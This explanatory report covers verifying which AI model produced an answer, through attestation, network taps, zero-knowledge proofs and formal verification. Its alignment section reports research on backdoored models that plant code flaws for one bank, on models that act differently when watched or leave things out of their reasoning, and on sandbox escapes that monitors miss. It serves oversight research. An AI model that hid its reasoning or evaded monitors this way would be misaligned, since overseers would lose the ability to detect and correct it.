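Even a perfect attestation describes only one virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that the owner could start a second one beside it, with a different model and no safeguards, and neither would detect the other. This matters to a regulator who wants to know everything a data centre did, though not to a customer who only wants to know where one answer came from. If a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, an owner who hid 1% of them could secretly run 10¹⁷ operations per second. In about 116 days, that adds up to 10²⁴ operations, a limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

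Confidential mode disables detailed profiling by design, because the GPU's performance counters can reveal secrets about the data being processed. Several groups therefore propose to measure total use by recording activity outside the chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes network taps on every cable that carries information into or out of a cluster. The taps record hashes of all traffic. An auditor can later pick parts of the record, and the provider must send the original data to a secure facility, which checks whether the data matches the hashes and whether the work complied with the rules. Passive optical splitters copy the signal, so neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. A gateway device also removes hidden signals that hashing wouldn't catch, such as messages encoded in the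 timing of data packets.

The tap would capture a user's prompt and the visible answer. Hidden reasoning would cross the cable only if the provider sent it, for instance in the encrypted blocks that some services return to customers. To check the reasoning, the secure facility would have to re-run the model and compare the results. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, but they estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

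Taps could also go inside the cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers placing one at each server or even each chip, where it would save random samples of the data going in and out. Analysts could compare these samples with the provider's declared programs. Taps further from the chips would show less of the computation, possibly too little to be useful.

The same report suggests that a verifier could look for undeclared models by filling most of a cluster's memory with random data and asking for it back. If 180 GB of a GPU's 183 GB held random data, there would be no room for a large secret model. In a related test, the GPU has to do a quick calculation with the declared weights, which it couldn't finish in time if they weren't already in its memory. Mauricio Baker of RAND, a research organisation, presented a proposal based on such memory tests at the AViD workshop.

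In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose using network taps to check training. They compare a passive tap owned by the auditor with a network card that attests to its own software. The card would be easier to install in existing clusters, but the auditor would have to trust its firmware and supply chain. Neither would capture traffic between GPUs inside one server. They estimate that a usable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and list 13 unsolved research problems.

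Every scheme that re-runs samples needs somewhere to run them. For a single company, an auditor's own machines might be enough. Rival countries would need a data centre that both trusted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that this is hard because each side would have to believe that none of the many firms in the supply chain had planted a weakness in the chips. Open-source processors would be easier to check, but they are far slower than modern AI chips. Building a trusted data centre could take years of joint work, although several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the chips weren't trustworthy.

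Work on the components has started. At the AViD workshop in May 2026, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype for re-running inference despite rounding differences, and Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were hiring engineers to build verification systems. Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp described early work on classifying what a chip is doing from its power use. Power sensors don't depend on the chip maker's keys and reveal few trade secrets, but they give only a rough picture of the workload. They might help distinguish training from inference, but that is far from identifying which model produced a particular answer.

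## Judging whether the verifier itself can be trusted

A verifier program's output is usually a single word, "accept" or "reject". An auditor who relies on it trusts the program's authors and the mathematics behind it, much as a user of attested hardware trusts the chip maker. Before relying on an accepted proof, the auditor should ask:

- how likely a false statement is to pass, and after how many attempts;
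- whether the program that ran matches the protocol that someone proved sound;
- which mathematical problems an attacker would have to solve;
- how often honest answers fail, and what happens when no proof arrives.

### Reading a soundness figure

The soundness target in *FlashProve-Next* is an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ against 2⁶⁴ attempts. The number of attempts matters because the provider derives the random challenges from its own messages, so it can retry in private until a false proof passes. To meet the target, each attempt must have a far smaller chance of success:

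2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁴ = 2⁻⁴⁰

If each attempt instead had a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of success, a provider making a billion attempts per second would make 2⁴⁰ attempts in about 18 minutes and would probably have a false proof by then. At the same speed, 2⁶⁴ attempts would take 585 years on one machine, or seven months on a thousand.

An auditor also needs to know what counts as an attempt. Song counts every new challenge over the life of the service, including those for abandoned proofs and ones the provider prepared in advance. Honest proofs also use up part of the allowance. Solberg gives Sable's bound for one false statement, so the two figures cover different things even where they are close.

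Both the target and the number of attempts affect how much a system has to check. With the default thresholds, Song needs this many random checks for each of the three parts of the computation:

| Attempts allowed | Error of 2⁻²⁰ | Error of 2⁻⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 2³⁰ | 51 | 71 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 85 | 105 |

The less compute-intensive mode uses 153 checks, 51 per part. It assumes a provider can make at most 2³⁰ attempts, because someone else supplies the random number. If a provider could make 2⁶⁴ attempts, the bound would be 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻⁵¹ = 2¹³, which would guarantee nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

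Solberg's figure of 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt for Sable already includes the computational puzzle, which requires about 2³⁰ hash calculations each time the provider tries to beat the weakest step. Without the puzzle, a single try would succeed with probability about 2⁻⁷³. A provider that can calculate 2⁶⁴ hashes therefore gets about 2³⁴ tries, and its overall chance of success is 2³⁴ × 2⁻⁷³ = 2⁻³⁹. Someone who multiplied 2⁻⁷³ by 2⁶⁴ would get about 1 in 500 and wrongly conclude that Sable was weak.

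The estimated chance of accepting a false proof can also depend on which mathematical analysis the designer uses. Song's newer method tests encoded data at random positions. The first full run tested 100 positions, a number justified by a provisional analysis. Under the established analysis, a false proof passes each test with a probability of at most 9/16, so its chance of passing all 100 is at most about 2⁻⁸³, which is weaker than the 2⁻¹⁰⁶ the design requires. Song then raised the number of tests to 128, which meets the requirement, and proving took no longer. But the verifier still accepts proofs with as few as 72 tests, for which the established analysis gives only 2⁻⁶⁰. An auditor who wants the stronger guarantee therefore has to check how many tests were used as well as whether the verifier accepted the proof.

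Both designers disclose steps that existing theorems don't fully cover. Song still assumes part of the analysis of the newer method. Solberg knows of no published theorem for the exact way Sable combines data of different lengths. The estimated error from that step is about 2⁻¹⁶³, so small that the estimate could be wrong by a large factor without changing Sable's overall figure.

### From the paper to the running program

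An error can occur in the protocol on paper, in its formal statement or in the code. Suppose the protocol on paper requires a value between 0 and 99. The formal statement might allow 100 by mistake, and the program might leave out the check. A correct proof of the formal statement would not reveal either error.

The FlashProve team wrote its formal statements in Lean, a programming language in which a mathematical proof compiles only if every step follows. The theorems cover soundness, zero knowledge and completeness (honest proofs pass). Lean checks each proof with a small program called the kernel. Lean (2026) lists several independently written kernels, in C++, Rust and Lean, and notes that disagreements between them expose bugs that a single kernel would miss.

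FlashProve uses the same idea for its two verifiers. The slow one is written in Lean, and the team proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The fast one is written in C++ for everyday use. Pogorelec reports that the two agreed on every test proof. Their agreement is good evidence against ordinary programming mistakes, but an attacker would look for an unusual proof on which they disagree. If a lot depends on one answer, an auditor could run the slow verifier on its proof too.

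Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code might not match. According to Pogorelec, someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to check, and the team supplies an interactive viewer to help.

The program that makes the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug in it can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it could reveal secrets. For example, if the prover hid the numbers 7 and 9 by adding the same random mask, 50, to both, it would send 57 and 59, and anyone could see that the secrets differ by 2. Song warns against reusing masks for this reason. Song also notes that FlashProve's formal proof of zero knowledge covers single requests but not yet batches, although the published speed of 110 tokens per second depends on batching.

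*FlashProve-Next* has 696 Lean declarations, none with a placeholder for a missing proof, but nothing in Lean yet connects the code that builds the equations to the abstract equations in the theorem. Song lists this gap, and that list is more informative to an auditor than the number of declarations.

Developers of SP1, a system that proves the results of ordinary computer programs, have gone further in closing such a gap. The Ethereum Foundation describes a Lean verification of SP1's core that checks 62 processor instructions against the official definition of the RISC-V instruction set. A related project on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, proves that the constraints SP1's code actually enforces allow only the right result. A language model has no official definition like the one for an instruction such as ADD, so an auditor must also decide whether to accept the whole-number version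 as the definition of the model.

Tests with deliberately false proofs help check what formal proofs don't cover. Solberg corrupted each message of a proof in turn and confirmed that the verifier rejected every version. Other tests used forged values that would satisfy Sable's equations only because both sides left the same remainder. The verifier rejected one such forgery but accepted it after Solberg removed the relevant limit from the code, which confirms that the limit had blocked it. These tests used a small two-layer model.

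Such work has exposed flaws in the designs. When a simulated provider skipped every second layer, saving 38% of the work, an early version of Song's accounting counted only about 0.01% of the computation as wrong. Song changed the rules so that skipped layers count for at least the work they save.

### Reading what a machine has formalised

AI models now write much of this Lean code. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes using Anthropic's Claude to formalise VEIL, a method from the cryptography company Succinct for adding zero knowledge to hash-based proof systems. VEIL depended on about 30 pages of new arguments that had not yet been peer reviewed. Anthropic lists Dalal as an author of FlashProve, so the experience is relevant to that system too.

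Claude wrote the proofs with little supervision, because a wrong proof doesn't compile in Lean. The definitions and theorem statements took most of the human work. Lean can't check whether a statement means what its authors intended, so people have to read it, and a full protocol can take a thousand lines to state.

Claude's statements contained mistakes that were easy to miss, and it often reversed the order of "for every" and "there exists". The order matters because saying that every lock has a key doesn't mean that one key opens them all. The definition of zero knowledge requires a simulator, a program that can imitate the proof without being given the secret. If a theorem allowed a different simulator for each secret, the simulator could simply contain the secret, and the theorem wouldn't guarantee that the proof hides it.

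Claude also defined dishonest provers that were too weak because, at a given round, they lacked information that a real attacker would already have. A theorem about such a prover can be true without ruling out a real attack.

Formalising VEIL exposed one genuine error in the paper. Dalal's team had claimed that a protocol revealed exactly nothing to an honest verifier, but it could leak a negligible amount of information. Dalal says this makes no difference in practice. The formalisation took one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas doing it by hand typically takes about ten times as long. Dalal recommends that people write the definitions and statements themselves and leave only the proofs to the model.

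An auditor can automate part of the review with Reservoir's *SafeVerify*. It compares submitted Lean code with a specification and guards against extra axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof, but someone still has to read the specification.

### Hashes and elliptic curves

FlashProve and Sable rely mainly on hash functions. To forge a commitment, an attacker would have to find two inputs with the same hash. Their security analyses also use the common idealisation that the hash function's outputs are truly random. *FlashProve-Next* uses a second hash function, Poseidon2, inside its proofs, and needs a further assumption about it that Song calls heuristic. Solberg avoided this kind of hash in Sable, although with it a planned method for shrinking the proofs would need several times less computation.

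zkLLM and zkGPT use commitments based on elliptic curves. Points on such a curve can be added together, so anyone can start from a point G and calculate 5G, which is G + G + G + G + G. With a suitable curve and a very large multiplier, working out the multiplier from the result is infeasible. To commit to a value m, the provider picks a random number r and publishes

C = mG + rH

where H is another public point. Suppose the provider discovered that H = 5G. A commitment to 7 with r = 2 would be 7G + 10G = 17G, and a commitment to 2 with r = 3 would be 2G + 15G, which is also 17G. The provider could commit to one weight and later claim another.

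A large quantum computer could find such relations between points. Researchers know of no comparable shortcut against good hash functions. But elliptic curves allow much shorter proofs, so the choice is a trade-off between proof size and long-term security.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. They are withholding their methods.

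The statement contains no named algorithms and nothing about proof systems, so it isn't evidence that any particular proof system, including a hash-based one, is safe or broken.

An auditor can still list everything a proof depends on, which may include more than the proof system. For example, a customer might download the model's commitment over an ordinary encrypted connection, or rely on a digital signature to confirm who published it. If an attacker could forge that signature, the customer might check a sound proof against the wrong model's commitment. Old evidence also needs care, because the date a weakness was announced doesn't show when an attack first became possible. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that the weaknesses they found have always existed.

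### When an honest provider fails

A false rejection occurs when a verifier wrongly flags an honest provider as cheating. *FlashProve-Next* and Sable had none in their main tests, but rare ones are still possible. If n independent cases all pass, the false rejection rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

| Test | Honest cases | Failures | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
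| Song, two models | 392,928 pieces of computation | 0 | 1 in 131,000 |
| Song, five models on newer hardware | 1.85 million pieces | 0 | 1 in 615,000 |
| Song, normalisation and other steps | 1.96 million rows | 0 | 1 in 650,000 |
| Solberg, real text | 3,464 passages | 0 | 1 in 1,150 |

These rates are per case, and Song's default proof checks at least 210 pieces of computation. If one piece in 615,000 failed, about one honest reply in 2,900 would fail, and a service that proved 1,000 replies a day would face a false accusation about every three days. Song's target is less than one failure in a million replies. Showing that by testing alone would take about 660 million pieces without a failure, and more in practice, because pieces from the same prompt aren't independent.

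Song relies instead on a theorem that an honest run always passes if the chips and software stay within their declared rounding limits. Whether they do has to be tested. Besides the PyTorch setting that broke the limits, Song found an activation function that returned exactly zero where the correct value was different. The error was five times the tiny amount permitted, and Song loosened the limit.

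Loosening a check's limits makes it less likely to flag honest providers but can also let dishonest ones pass. For example, the router in a mixture-of-experts model sometimes gives two experts the same score, so a fair check has to accept either. None of 73,728 honest routing decisions failed the check, but when Song swapped an expert for a single token, it caught only 11.5% of the swaps in one model and 38% in another.

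Sable would fail by refusing when values go out of range. Solberg's test on real text covered 3.45 million prompt tokens but no generated replies. Another 160 sequences of repeated, random or otherwise unusual text also passed. Before a repair, nine rare tokens across two models caused failures when they came first in a prompt. Someone who knew the weights might still find an input that causes a failure.

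A refusal to produce a proof can also leak information. Suppose a provider uses one of two hidden prompts. With prompt A, a certain request fails to produce a proof once in a million times, and with prompt B it never fails. If the provider used A, someone who sent the request a million times would have a 63% chance of seeing a failure, which would reveal the prompt.

Reporting the failure as an outage would still leak information, because the outage would depend on the hidden computation. Song therefore allows outages only for reasons unrelated to secrets, such as a hardware fault or planned maintenance. If an honest reply fails because of rounding, the provider must disclose the failure and correct or withdraw the configuration. Proofs also have a fixed size and arrive at fixed times, since a proof that took longer for some hidden prompts would leak information too.

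A dishonest provider may send no proof. In one of Song's tests, a server secretly ran a model with weights rounded to 4 bits. The proof failed a check by the provider's own software, which then withheld it. A customer would therefore have received no proof to reject. An auditor should agree on a deadline with the provider in advance, and count overdue proofs as well as rejected ones.

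## What a valid proof shows about alignment

An auditor who accepts a proof usually wants to conclude more than that a particular model ran. The full argument has four steps:

1. This answer came from model M.
2. M is the model that evaluators tested.
3. The tests showed that M is safe.
4. So this answer is safe.

Proofs can establish the first two steps. The third depends on how good the tests were, and the fourth depends on how well a finding about a model's general behaviour applies to one answer.

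A harmful model passes every check as long as it runs as committed. For example, a developer could train a model to add a hidden security flaw whenever it writes software for a particular bank. If the developer commits to the weights and serves the model as promised, every flawed program comes with a valid proof. An auditor who re-ran the model would get the same flawed program, and hardware attestation would correctly identify the software that was running. Lowering the soundness error wouldn't help either, because the developer's claim about what ran is true.

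### Matching the tested model to the served one

With provable inference, outside evaluators can demand proofs for the answers in their tests and publish the model's commitment with the results. Customers can then check their own proofs against the same commitment. If the provider swaps the model after the tests, it either can't produce valid proofs or has to publish a new commitment, which shows everyone that the old results may no longer apply.

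*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A proof of a model's identity is useful for audits and investigations. For example, investigators who want to reproduce a harmful answer first need to know which model gave it. Monitoring depends much more on what the model did than on its identity.

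Evaluators need to test the same version of the model that customers check with a proof. FlashProve and Sable prove the computations of a version that uses whole numbers, and this version sometimes answers differently from the original. If evaluators tested only the original, their results might not apply to the version in the proof. Evaluators would also need to include the service's hidden prompt in their tests.

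Providers often add filters that block certain requests or answers, and a proof about the model doesn't show whether those filters were on. AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model's behavior in those tests may be worse than what customers encounter.

### What tests can miss

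Even thorough tests only sample a model's behaviour. If evaluators send 3,000 requests and get no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. A service that answered a million similar requests a day might then produce 1,000 harmful answers, each with a valid proof. The fourth step would be wrong for those answers even though the evaluators had done their work well.

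The estimate also assumes that the model treats test requests like real ones. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, the third step would be false even though the first two held, because the model would have the same weights, and so the same commitment, in the test and in service.

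Proofs stop a provider from reserving its best model for evaluators. Evaluators who demand them can therefore be sure which model they are testing without hiding who they are, but they still have to make their requests look real to the model.

Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant behaviour that no feasible amount of testing will reveal.

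### Whether the written reasoning explains the answer

An auditor who can open a committed trace might look for the missing evidence in the hidden reasoning. If a model wrote that it was behaving well because it had recognised a test, the auditor would know not to rely on the result. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a broader term, monitorability, as how well an observer can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

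AISI published its latest results on 2 December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. The evidence comes from pre-release tests of frontier models.

In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the hardest problems earlier models could solve would take an estimated six minutes or so. A proof could show that GPT-6 Astra produced such an answer without writing any reasoning, but the auditor would still have no reasoning to read.

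AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words of reasoning. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

A third test measured how often models could escape a simulated sandbox, which restricts what a program can do, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs where the model refused, which were 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs. A newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer, succeeded in 32% of its attempts.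 The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

These results concern different abilities, and lacking any one of them can make a monitor fail. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for written reasoning, or chain of thought, to be a useful check. The last condition, that the monitor catches the harm, can fail because the monitor is weak, cooperates with the model or misses an evasion. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, all five would hold only 59% of the time. The framework pairs each condition with an indicator that developers could publish, so outsiders can see which condition failed first.

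Several studies from October examine why a model's reasoning might leave out what matters. In *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), a separate monitor reads a model's reasoning but not its final answer, and tries to predict something about the model's behaviour. Some tests add an outside influence for the monitor to detect, such as a hint about the answer to a hard science question or an instruction that rewards deliberately wrong answers. Others ask the monitor which theorems the model used, or whether the model will admit that it lacks information it needs.

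Across 12 models, the study compared these scores with how well each model followed instructions on how to write its reasoning. The relationship varied with the instruction and the test. AISI's finding that recent models are better at leaving things out is therefore concerning, but it doesn't show that they are harder to monitor in every respect.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that a model can leave out part of its reasoning even when a problem is too hard to solve without writing the steps down. It distinguishes why a model gave an answer from which steps it took. For instance, a model might need to write out a long calculation yet never mention the hint that made it prefer one result. An auditor who checked every line of the calculation would still not know about the hint.

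Even a proven token count seems to be a poor guide to how monitorable a latent-reasoning model is. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two looped models from the Ouro family on eight tasks. On most tasks, the models wrote about as much text with eight loops as with four. Across 32 comparisons, changes in monitorability had a rank correlation of only 0.248 with changes in reasoning length. A correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 17% of the time.

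How much a model's reasoning reveals depends heavily on its training. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several practices that can make reasoning less informative. If developers penalise a model when a monitor flags its reasoning, the model may learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. The same can happen if the reasoning leaks into the material a grader sees. The paper adds another cause, a reward that doesn't match what the developers wanted. Any such training would change the weights and therefore the commitment to them, but a new commitment doesn't show what changed or why.

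Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning had become less informative, including cases where pressure from a monitor had caused the loss. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. On three safety benchmarks, it also helped monitors predict the behaviour of models whose reasoning had not degraded. According to the paper, however, readable reasoning can look like a complete account of a model's computation when the model learned to produce that reasoning because it helped with the output.

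OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that it also helps to ask a model follow-up questions and show the monitor the reasoning behind its replies. A proof could confirm that the same model gave those replies. But the replies come from a new calculation, so the auditor still has to judge whether they explain the original answer.

### Proving a test score

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) try to bring part of the third step inside the proof by proving how well a model scores on a test. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that can be checked quickly, without exchanging messages with the prover. The provider runs the model on every item in a dataset and proves each result. Anyone can then check the proofs, confirm that they all refer to the same weights, and add up the score. If customers later doubt an answer,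 they can challenge the provider to prove that the same weights produced it.

The models South and colleagues tested were small, with at most 250,000 parameters according to a comparison by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, the proofs for the whole test took up less than 100 MB. South and colleagues also tried a small language model on part of a programming test, where every generated token needed its own proof.

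A proven score can still be misleading. If a face recognition system is right for 99% of 900 photos of one group and 60% of 100 photos of another, its overall accuracy is (891 + 60) ÷ 1,000, or 95.1%. South and colleagues cite real systems that did much better on white and male faces than their overall accuracy suggested. If the provider publishes every result, outsiders can find such a gap, but competitors can also use the results to train a copy of the system. If the provider proves only the overall accuracy, the results stay private but the gap stays hidden.

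The choice of dataset matters even more. In the basic scheme, the provider makes the claim and can choose the test. If it ran 20 independent tests and had a 10% chance of passing each by luck, it would have an 88% chance of passing at least one, and could publish only the results of the tests it passed. It could also train the model on the test questions.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prevents such training by having the developer commit to the weights before the auditor reveals the test texts. The auditor chooses a measure and a range of acceptable values before the developer commits. Once the developer has the texts, it runs the committed model on them and proves the resulting value without revealing the weights.

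A safety check could use harmful requests, each followed by a refusal. For each refusal to which the model gives probability p, the measure adds

−ln(p)

A lower total means the model is more likely to refuse. If a model refuses two requests with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the total is 0.105 + 0.511 = 0.616. A model with refusal probabilities of 1 and 0.54 would have the same total, although it would comply with the second request nearly half the time. The proof certifies only the total, so the auditor has to choose a measure that reflects the harm in question.

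Liang and colleagues measured 131 seconds of proving and less than half a second of checking for a model with 13 billion parameters and texts of 512 tokens. These times cover the model's main operations, not a complete proof. The protocol also assumes that the auditor reports the result truthfully. Someone who wasn't present would need evidence that the auditor chose the texts after the commitment.

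The fixed order stops a developer from fitting the weights to the test, but a model could still recognise the style of a safety test and adjust its response. A 512-token text also would not reveal much about behaviour that emerges over a long task, such as an attempt to escape from a sandbox.

Evaluators may also want to keep their tests secret, because a developer that has seen a test can train its next model to pass it, and because some tests contain sensitive or even classified material. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, which develops privacy software, discussed audits in which the developer never shares its model and the auditor never shares the test.

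Attested hardware suits such an audit. Both sides inspect the program that will run the test, then encrypt their material and send it to a TEE that releases only the result. The signed result shows that this program produced this score from these inputs. The auditor chooses the test, but both sides have to trust the chip maker, and the auditor needs a hash of the weights to connect the result to the deployed model. The workshop summary gives no model sizes for these audits. Asad and Grunseid's tests showed that attested GPUs can already run models with hundreds of billions of parameters, so size is probably a smaller obstacle here than for zero-knowledge proofs.

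### Proofs of training

Evidence about how a model was trained could rule out some dangers that tests might miss, such as secret training on examples about a particular bank. But proving training is much harder than proving an answer, because each training step includes a forward pass, a backward pass to compute the weight changes, and the weight update. Liang and colleagues report that one earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for VGG-11, an image classifier.

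VeriLoRA handled a language model with 13 billion parameters, but only for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, proving each fine-tuning step took about 250 seconds. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take about 29 days.

Their own proposal aims to cover all of pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Before training starts, the developer would publish a hash that fixes the architecture, the dataset and the initial weights. During training, the developer would commit to intermediate values at every step, and the auditor would then pick steps for the developer to prove. To prove them, the developer would have to keep recent copies of the weights. For a model with 405 billion parameters, each copy takes up about 810 GB, so copies from 100 steps would take up about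 81 TB.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run, not counting the proofs. Nobody has yet measured the cost on a run of that size. The design could check developers' claims about how much computation they used. The EU AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations, and regulators currently rely on developers to report the number.

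The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning after pre-training. Developers use that stage to shape much of a model's conduct, and it can also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. A proof of pre-training would therefore leave out some of the training most relevant to alignment. Even a complete record of the data would not establish what the model learned from it, though it would help investigators decide where to look.

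| Work | What it certifies | Who chooses the test | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | The score of committed weights on a dataset | The provider, unless an auditor insists on a dataset | 250,000 parameters |
| Liang and colleagues | The value of a measure for committed weights | The auditor, after the commitment | 13 billion parameters, main operations only |
| Audits inside a TEE | The result of a private test on a private model | The auditor | – |
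| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning | No test | 13 billion parameters |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | A pre-training run | No test, but the auditor picks the steps to check | Design only |

### What a regulator could check

Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under such rules, Constantin writes, regulators could check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. The regulator would keep a list of approved commitments and ask for proofs of a random sample of answers.

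Showing what all the hardware is doing is harder. A billion tokens from a model with 17 billion active parameters take about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, could do that work in 3.4 seconds at full speed, or about half a minute at a tenth of full speed. Proving those tokens at FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second per chip would keep the whole cluster busy for about 15 minutes. A provider therefore couldn't account for all of its computing time with such proofs, which also don't show which chip did the work or when.

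Proofs could be more useful alongside a complete log of how a company uses its chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies keep such a log and publish the share of use that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, pacing cuts that share from 66% to 20%, and serving customers then takes up 51%. They argue that a basic log would be too easy to cheat under a real slowdown, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. An auditor could ask for proofs of some entries recorded as serving customers.

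A proof of inference would look the same whether the model was serving customers, helping researchers write code and run experiments, or generating large amounts of text for reinforcement learning. The auditor would also need evidence of who requested the answers.

### Whether identity is worth proving

The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary describes proof of which model is running as a foundation for transparency. Without it, even an excellent evaluation might describe a model that is no longer in use. Companies or countries that agreed to slow AI development would also need credible evidence from one another. The best counterargument is that such proof does little by itself. If customers saw the word "verified" beside every answer, many would assume the model was safe, and a provider could advertise its proofs while neglecting its tests.

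A critic could argue that proofs certify the wrong thing, because the main danger is that the model a developer meant to run will behave badly. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points to recent incidents in which AI agents did not behave as intended, including one during the institute's own testing. Proof that the intended model was running would not have prevented such behaviour. Defenders of proofs can reply that fixing a bad model also requires knowing which model is running. A developer that promises to withdraw a model needs some way to show that it has done so, and an evaluator who finds a fault needs to know which services use the faulty model.

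A proof that a supplier runs the tested model helps less when the tests are the larger source of doubt. Suppose a bank is 95% sure that its supplier runs the tested model and 70% sure that the tests would have found any serious danger. If the two are independent, the bank can be 66.5% sure of both. A perfect proof would raise that only to 70%, whereas better tests that made the bank 90% sure of finding any serious danger would raise it to 85.5%, so the bank should ask for better tests first.

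Two rival governments might each be only 50% sure that the other runs the model it declared. With the same 70% confidence in the tests, their overall confidence starts at 35%. A perfect proof of identity would raise it to 70%, while the better tests would raise it only to 45%, so these governments should prioritize the proof.
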